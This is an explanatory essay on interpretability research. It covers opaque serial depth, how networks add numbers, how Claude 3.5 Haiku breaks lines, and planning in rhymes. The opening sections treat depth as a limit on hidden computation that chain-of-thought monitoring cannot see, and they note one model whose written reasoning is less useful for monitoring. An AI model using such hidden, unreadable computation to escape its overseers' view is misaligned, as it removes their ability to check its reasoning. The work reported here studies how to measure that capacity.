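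A language model's forward pass also combines a limited number of steps in sequence with an enormous number in parallel. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to count the sequential steps, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read.

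To calculate it, they first break the network into simple operations. Adding two numbers counts as one step, and so does multiplying them or taking the larger of the two. Applying a function to a single number, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative, is also one step. The depth of the resulting circuit is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to an output. Different circuits can compute the same function, as the numbered boxes showed, so the researchers define the network's depth by the shallowest one:

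Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C of permitted size that compute f, of the length of the longest path in C

The permitted size can grow at most polynomially with the network's number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Without that limit, a giant lookup table could make a deep network count as shallow. Finally, the researchers mark the points that people can read, such as the words a model writes, and restart the count at each one.

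Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a number (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs (one step), adds the four results in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative total with zero (one step). That makes 4.
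- The output multiplies four inputs (one step) and adds the results in pairs (two steps). That makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, even though the network performs 47 operations in all, because many of them happen at once. Widening each hidden layer from four neurons to 1,024 would raise the number of operations to about 2.1 million, but the depth only to 2 + 12 + 11 = 25.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts:

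| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the most recent 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and contribute 181 each. Reading the input and producing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and most of the extra depth comes from having more layers.

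These figures are far larger than Feldman's 100 steps, but they count smaller operations. A neuron that combined 4,096 inputs would count as 14 steps here: one to multiply, twelve to add and one to respond. A chain of 100 such neurons would therefore have a depth of 1,400. This count still treats neurons as simple adding machines, and real ones are more complicated.

### Why the design matters more than the size

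Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give formulas for how depth grows. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the depth is

O(L(log T + log D))

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, and D is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. The O means that the depth grows no faster than in proportion to what is inside the brackets. Each layer has to add up about D numbers, and each attention layer also adds up contributions from T tokens. Adding in pairs takes log D and log T rounds. The layers have to run one after another, so the formula multiplies by L. Doubling the length of the text adds just one round to each sum over tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, that comes to eight extra steps.

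A recurrent network instead carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so its depth is

O((L + T) log D)

A chain of computation in a recurrent network can move up through L layers and along T tokens, and each move takes about log D steps. With 26 layers, 32,768 tokens and D = 1,024, the transformer formula gives 650 and the recurrent formula gives 327,940, about 500 times as much. Constant factors would change both numbers, but the recurrent network's depth keeps growing in proportion to the length of the text.

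Some networks that run recurrently are less deep than this. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses Mamba, which usually updates a hidden state one token at a time. The same calculation can run in parallel with far fewer successive steps, like the search through the boxes, so Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a similar transformer.

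The measure is mainly useful in practice for thinking about written chain of thought. When a transformer works through a problem in words, the count restarts with every token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that complexity theorists believe some problems need many successive steps, however much a computer does in parallel. One example is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. A model with limited depth should struggle to do much of that in a single forward pass. It could do more if it fed its internal state back into itself without writing anything. A model that did so 1,000 times in a row would have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of one pass.

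The effect of other design choices on depth is less clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is probably shallower than an ordinary one. Their automatic calculator gave 4,096 for such a model with 91 billion parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and the second had 48, which accounts for much of the difference. The newer Gemma 4 family shows the opposite pattern. The same calculator gives 21,235 for its 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for its ordinary 31-billion-parameter one.

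### Which intermediate states can people read?

The count restarts wherever people can read what the model is doing, so someone has to decide where that is. The decision can matter a lot for DiffusionGemma, a version of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Each round passes the next one the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens the model is considering there. People can't read these numbers directly.

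Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. If the lists of numbers count as unreadable, the 48 rounds form one hidden computation with an upper bound of 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is normally about three times too big.

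To find out which answer was better, the researchers limited the information passed between rounds, keeping either the eight most likely tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. With either limit, the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They then examined the kept tokens in responses to 800 real user requests. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. So the numbers seem mostly to represent guesses about the final text, which favours the lower bound.

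Sheffield and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the same model. They count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens or other material people can understand, such as images. The model must also have learned what this material means by imitating human material, and must not have been changed since then to treat it as another kind of data. DiffusionGemma's lists of numbers don't meet these conditions, so Sheffield and colleagues count the model as very deep. They consider the work of Engels and colleagues worthwhile, but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow.

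Oddly, Sheffield and colleagues' rule also counts a model's written reasoning as readable even if it gradually turns into gibberish during ordinary training. They accept this because they want developers to be able to work out a model's depth before training it. A rule based on how the reasoning turned out would be closer to what people care about, but nobody could apply it in advance.

Even a state that people can read may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose text reads "The answer is 8" in one round and "The answer is 7" in the next. A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. Written chain of thought often explains more because it imitates how people set out their reasons.

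### Possible depth and actual depth

All of these figures are upper bounds on what a network could do, so we can learn little from them about what it does on a particular occasion. The calculation uses only the network's design, so a Gemma 3 model with random, untrained parameters has the same bound as the trained model. The bound is also the same for every token at a given length of text, whether the model is completing "once upon a" or answering a sum. Memorising that 36+59 is 95 would not lower a model's opaque serial depth.

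The numbers also depend on what counts as a step. Sheffield and colleagues allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which lets them merge several of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' steps into one. They also look harder for shortcuts. For Gemma 3 1B, they get at most 73 steps for each of the 22 short-range layers and 79 for each of the other four. The total for all the layers is at most 1,922, compared with 4,442 under the earlier count. They recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

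A long chain of steps can also contain very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues give the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because some of its calculations take many successive steps but do hardly any work. They call this a flaw in their definition. Apart from such cases, depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on their measure, because developers have mostly made models think for longer in words.

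The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the change, but they say the cause is unclear.

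Sheffield and colleagues recommend testing what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, to learn more about how much depth it uses. They warn that the results are hard to interpret. A model may fail at a task it is able to do, and training meant to bring out that ability may teach it something new. Success shows that the model can do the task in one forward pass, but not which steps it takes.

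## How does a neural network add two numbers in a single step?

Testing can show that a network adds correctly in one forward pass, but researchers have to look inside it to find out how. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had an early success in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they analyzed a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. The network had 512 neurons and was far smaller than any chatbot.

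Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. When the total reaches the modulus, the count starts again from 0. Modulo 113, the possible answers run from 0 to 112, and 60 + 60 = 7.

### Adding with waves

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. With a small modulus such as 7, the number 3 is three-sevenths of the way round and 5 is five-sevenths. Adding them gives eight-sevenths, or one full turn plus one-seventh, which is the position of 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 is 1 modulo 7.

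A network can't literally turn a dial, but it can store a position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. These are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78

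Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score, which is higher the closer c is to this position on the circle:

score(c) = cos(2π(3 + 5 − c)/7)

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network outputs the number with the highest score, which is 1. It calculates all seven scores at once, without counting up to 8 or subtracting 7.

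With a modulus of 113, one wave is not enough because the positions are so close together. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so a slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could change the result.

A single faster wave doesn't help. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the circle, so neighbouring answers are well separated. But adding 8 moves it 112 places, almost a full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores within 0.0015 of the right one. Every frequency has a wrong answer that scores this close, but which answer it is depends on the frequency. At frequency 35, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99, so averaging the two waves brings its score down to almost zero.

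The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combines five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In an equal average of the five waves, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 0.52. This gap is more than 300 times as wide as the gap with one wave.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Without the five frequencies, the network did worse than if it had treated every answer as equally likely. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the intact network. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, learned the same method with different frequencies.

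None of these networks started out with this method. The main one was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and had memorised their answers after about 1,400 passes through them. It was still bad at the other pairs, and learned to answer them only after about 10,000 passes. For most of the time in between, its performance barely changed on either group.

Its mechanism was changing, though. The researchers took versions of the network from throughout training, removed the five frequencies, and tested each version on the pairs it had trained on. This hurt performance more in later versions, so the network was increasingly calculating answers it had previously memorised. The intact network's answers to those pairs were correct throughout, so testing it only on them would not have revealed the change.

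### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They called the method that adds angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention layer. The researchers also trained a network whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. This network also placed its numbers on circles, but it used the Pizza method, which doesn't need to multiply coordinates.

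The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway point between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the one between 1 and 5. The halfway point between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and 8 + 10 is also 6 on a clock. Every pair that adds up to 6 has its halfway point on the straight line from 3 to 9. Pairs that add up to 7 have theirs on a line at a slightly different angle. The network only has to work out which line the point is nearest to, or in other words, which slice of the pizza it is in. It can do this by adding numbers and ignoring minus signs, which is easy for simple neurons.

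The method fails when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. All the lines cross there, so the point gives no information about the answer. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

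Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a candidate answer, and w depends on the frequency. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers left the Pizza network with only one of its six circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three it got 91.4%, and with all six it got 100%.

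There are only 3,481 possible questions modulo 59, and both networks answer all of them correctly. An observer who sees only the answers could ask every question without finding a difference, as with lamps A and C. An observer who also sees the scores could find one, because the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are in the Pizza network, as the formula predicts, but not in the Clock network.

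The researchers then trained many networks with attention of varying strength. Strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, although some networks may have used a mixture. Many other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these methods unexplained.

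Later work disputes how different the Clock and the Pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both use an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only number from 0 to 104 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick out one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that the networks compute the same geometric function through different intermediate steps.

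These proposals are compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. The Clock and the Pizza can be one method when described generally and two when described in more detail, much as two people can both do long division but lay out their working differently. We still need the more detailed description to explain why the Pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

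Nobody trained Claude 3.5 Haiku specifically to add, and it uses the same layers for everything else it does. To see what its features do during addition, Lindsey and colleagues gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with one number along each side.

The plots contain simple shapes. A feature that responds when the sum is near 92 makes a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same when one number rises by as much as the other falls. A feature that responds when one of the numbers is near a certain value makes a horizontal or vertical band. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 makes a regular pattern of dots.

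The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows how such features work together:

1. Some features respond to the last digit of each number, and others to its exact value or approximate size.
2. At the equals sign, some features respond to the combination "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", and others to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".
3. The approximate combination activates features for "the sum is near 92". The combination of last digits activates features for "the sum ends in 5".
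4. Together, these lead to features for a sum ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

*Circuit Tracing* describes a further path of medium precision between the approximate and exact ones.

The estimate of 92 is off by three, but it still leads to 95, the nearest number that ends in 5. The next nearest, 85, is seven away. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1, although its explanation includes that step, because the estimate already provides the tens digit.

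The second step works like a small lookup table for pairs of digits, and *Circuit Tracing* explains why the model can't skip it. A feature adds up the influences on it and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose that a single feature had to detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. It would have to be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Let A(6) be the influence of a 6 in the first number, B(9) the influence of a 9 in the second, and so on, adjusted so that the threshold is zero. Then

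A(6) + B(9) > 0 and A(7) + B(8) > 0

Adding these together and rearranging gives

[A(6) + B(8)] + [A(7) + B(9)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be above zero, so the feature would also be active for 6 + 8, which ends in 4, or 7 + 9, which ends in 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step in which separate features respond to particular pairs of digits.

*Circuit Tracing* also reports interventions on this sum. When the researchers reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, and when they reversed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which is good evidence that it comes from a separate path. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but this is probably a coincidence, because the same pattern would have given 92 in the second case, from 6 + 6. The interventions therefore don't show exactly how the model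 arrives at an answer when one path is disrupted.

### The same feature in citations and tables

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation had started at minute 6. Earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.

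The researchers tested the feature's role in the citation by suppressing it and activating a feature for 9 + 9 instead. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to calculate the last digit. This is much better evidence of a calculation than a correct answer to 36 + 59, which the model could have memorised. A memorised answer to that sum would not obviously help the model predict a journal's date.

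Features for addition can also contribute to a longer calculation. When the model calculates (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting "9". But other features respond to the multiplication still to be done, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. The researchers don't know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, and their graphs leave out much of what happens even in the simple sum.

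### One algorithm or many partial rules?

Researchers disagree about whether language models add with a coherent algorithm or a loose collection of rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue for the collection of rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama model, they found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of its performance on each of the four basic arithmetic operations.

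Many of these neurons followed simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether a number was even. For 226 − 68, several neurons each slightly raised the score of 158, which together was enough for the model to output it. The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these.

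They then tested whether the types mattered by switching off all the neurons of one type. This reduced accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other types of neuron also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several types relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of irrelevant neurons.

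When the researchers looked at why the model makes mistakes, they found more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for the ones it got right, although they had suspected that it had too few rules for some problems. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some also failed to respond when they should have, such as a neuron for even numbers that misses some of them.

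In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models use a version of the Clock. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily forwards traces a spiral.

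For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 100 puts the numbers at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away. On the circle that repeats every 10, the numbers are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The other digits are at least 36 degrees away. As in the small network, the circles together identify the answer more clearly than any one alone.

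Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's internal representation of the first number in a sum with that of a different number. If the model was working on 20 + 59, for example, they could insert the representation of 36 and see how far the output moved towards 95. A representation calculated from the helix formula, which used only nine quantities, had about 86% of the effect of the real one. A polynomial fit had about 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

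The researchers also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the equals sign. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

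### Can both be true?

Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they looked at different parts of the same process, which partly explains their disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues studied when individual neurons are active and which answers they support, while Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the models represent numbers. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first account, while in the second it picks out one position on the circle that repeats every 10.

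*Circuit Tracing* compares the two accounts with its findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's approximate and exact paths resemble the slow and fast waves of the Clock. But some important features respond to sums that start with particular digits, such as sums in the nineties, and these don't fit the waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. The paper concludes that the model uses several heuristics in parallel rather than a single coherent procedure.

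The case for the Clock is weakest at the step where the model combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that certain layers turn two helices into a helix for the sum, but not how. They suspect that the layers use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but they couldn't isolate this calculation. Finding circles in a model doesn't establish that it uses the Clock, because the Pizza network also stores its numbers on circles and combines them differently. The model could instead combine the numbers using a large collection of partial rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock may be only one of several methods at work, and that the helix for the sum matters less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

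The case for heuristics is also weakened because the researchers chose the categories. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model in this way. Sorting neurons into types also doesn't rule out an organised process that connects them. Schoolbook addition, for example, relies on memorised sums of single digits, but it is still an algorithm because a fixed procedure determines which sums to look up and how to use the results.

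The models' mistakes on two-digit sums also don't show whether they use an algorithm, because a network could carry out a sound algorithm imprecisely. The evidence is strongest for a combined account, in which these models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and many neurons with simple, imperfect rules build up the answer from those representations. Whether that counts as an algorithm depends on how organised a process must be to qualify.

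Research on both sides has continued. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies the geometry of arithmetic in language models, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines heuristic neurons on problems written in symbols, words and code. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained on modular addition combines periodic features (waves) using the same trigonometric identities.

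The original dispute concerns only numbers that a model reads as a single token. Some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, read each digit separately, so they must either combine the digits first or add them in some other way. Nikankin and colleagues say that an analysis of such a model might reach different conclusions, because the methods people use for arithmetic also depend on separating a number into digits.

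## What lies behind a line break, a rhyme or a one-word answer?

Deciding where to end a line of text takes arithmetic too. Emails, source code and court judgments often have a fixed line width, so a language model trained to imitate them has to learn when to start a new line. A person can see when a line is full, but the model has only a sequence of tokens to work from.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. In their main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which needs five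 characters and fits. Both lines are 42 characters long, so the right choice also depends on a word the model hasn't written yet.

The input contains none of the numbers this calculation needs. Each token reaches the model as a code number unrelated to the number of letters in the token. The text doesn't state the line width either. Each earlier line only narrows it down, because the width must be at least the length of that line but too small to also fit the next word. Even so, when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

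### Counting the characters

The model's first layers build up a count of the characters in the line from the lengths of its tokens. Much of this work happens in attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each bring in information from particular earlier positions. No single head counts precisely. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head takes its information from the last newline (the token that starts a new line) and pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Later it takes information from the most recent tokens instead. Once it has stopped using the newline altogether, the line must contain about eight tokens, so the head pushes the estimate towards 40 characters. It also adjusts the estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

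Other heads do the same with different starting points, and their contributions add up. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven across the first two layers account for 97%.

The researchers found ten features that respond to the count. Each covers a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises. The features mark places along a continuous, twisting curve, which the researchers found by averaging the model's internal activity at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variation.

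Storing the count on a curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish 41 from 42 despite some noise, without very large values. On a straight line, gaps that wide between 150 counts would make the highest values enormous. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but require 150 dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the width

The curve also makes it easier to work out how many characters are left on the line. The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, and certain attention heads compare the count with the width. In a simplified version, the count and the width are each shown on a dial that turns 2 degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. If a head turns the count dial forward by 16 degrees, the two dials line up exactly when eight characters are left. The same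 turn works for any width, so it also moves a count of 72 from 144 degrees to 160, the position for a width of 80.

Attention heads compare quantities by multiplying them. If the model stored the count and the width as plain numbers, their product would grow whenever either number did. Storing them as positions on a curve makes the product peak when they are close together. Gurnee and colleagues measured how well the two curves matched on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best match was about 0.25 before the head's rotation and almost 1 after it, with the count slightly below the width.

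One such head isn't enough, because its response peaks somewhere between 5 and 17 characters left and is about the same at both. The model uses several heads that peak at different distances from the edge, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

Finally, the model has to check whether the next word fits. It represents the number of characters left and the length of the expected word along roughly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph. A straight boundary can then separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary of this kind scored the place that needed a line break above the place that didn't in 91% of pairs. In the aluminium example, the most influential feature in the attribution graph becomes active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for "aluminum"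 and a feature for the approaching edge.

### Is the count a real step?

Much of this evidence comes from probes, which are simple programs that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. Near the start of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a probe can account for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Unused information is a trace of the input or of some other calculation. The character count, for example, rises with the number of tokens. Information is an intermediate step only if changing it changes the output as expected from the proposed mechanism.

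Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the dimensions that hold the count. This made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. Then, in the aluminium example, they replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters left.

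They also used the mechanism to design a kind of optical illusion. In listings of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark the start of a section, and some of the counting heads count from them instead of from the last newline. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium text without changing the length of the lines. Those heads then took some of their information from the "@@", so the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, and those that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. Someone testing the model only from outside would have had little reason to try "@@".

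The researchers first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They were training probes to find a mixture of position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They leave parts of the mechanism unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width.

### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in models anyone can download. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained probes at each layer to predict the character count. In the table, a probe score of 1 means a perfect prediction.

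| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe score | Layer with best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |

The models that did well had a smooth curve ordered by character count. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech also found features that peak at particular positions in the line, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike in Haiku, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, and three dimensions usually captured nearly all of the variation. The difference in dimensions may come partly from the text, since T-Tech used only one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many. Pythia 410M did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has more parameters, so size doesn't explain which models succeed. T-Tech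 suggests that the training data matters more.

T-Tech didn't change the count inside any of these models, so its results don't show that the models use it. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe scores, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. Either the smaller model fails at some later step, or the count that the probe reads is partly a by-product that the model doesn't use. With a single line width of about 150 characters, the number of characters used and the number left also contain the same information, so a probe can't show which of them the model represents.

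### From Dallas to Austin

Gurnee and colleagues had to discover which quantities the model was using, but researchers can sometimes guess the intermediate step in advance. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

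Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a path through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it. In their attribution graph, the first path runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

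In the best test, the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and left the word "Dallas" in the question. The model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, and replacing the Texas features would not have changed the answer if they had no effect on it. Still, the experiment doesn't show how much the Texas step contributed to the original answer, because the direct association also favours "Austin".

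This kind of circuit may be common. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that researchers had already found a similar one for multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model.

### Preparing a rhyme

When a model writes a rhyme, an intermediate step can come several words before the rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, so it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

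When the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green", the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between. They helped produce "like", which leads into a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them made the model choose a transition suited to "habit". When the researchers injected a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

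The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model sometimes improvises.

Hanna and Ameisen use this kind of evidence to define planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later, and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word or concept. Predicting a future word from a model's activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the model wouldn't need to plan.

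Researchers found short-range planning in Qwen3, a family of open models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", and features for "accountant" were active before it did. When the researchers suppressed such features, the models became less likely to write "an".

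Couplets gave a different result. In the larger models, changing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line made the second line end in the new sound about 40% of the time, so these features are an intermediate step. To test whether earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written after the change. They then had the model complete both lines while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in each, so the words in the altered line had done little to prepare for it. These models mostly seem to retrieve the sound from the first line when they get near the end of the second.

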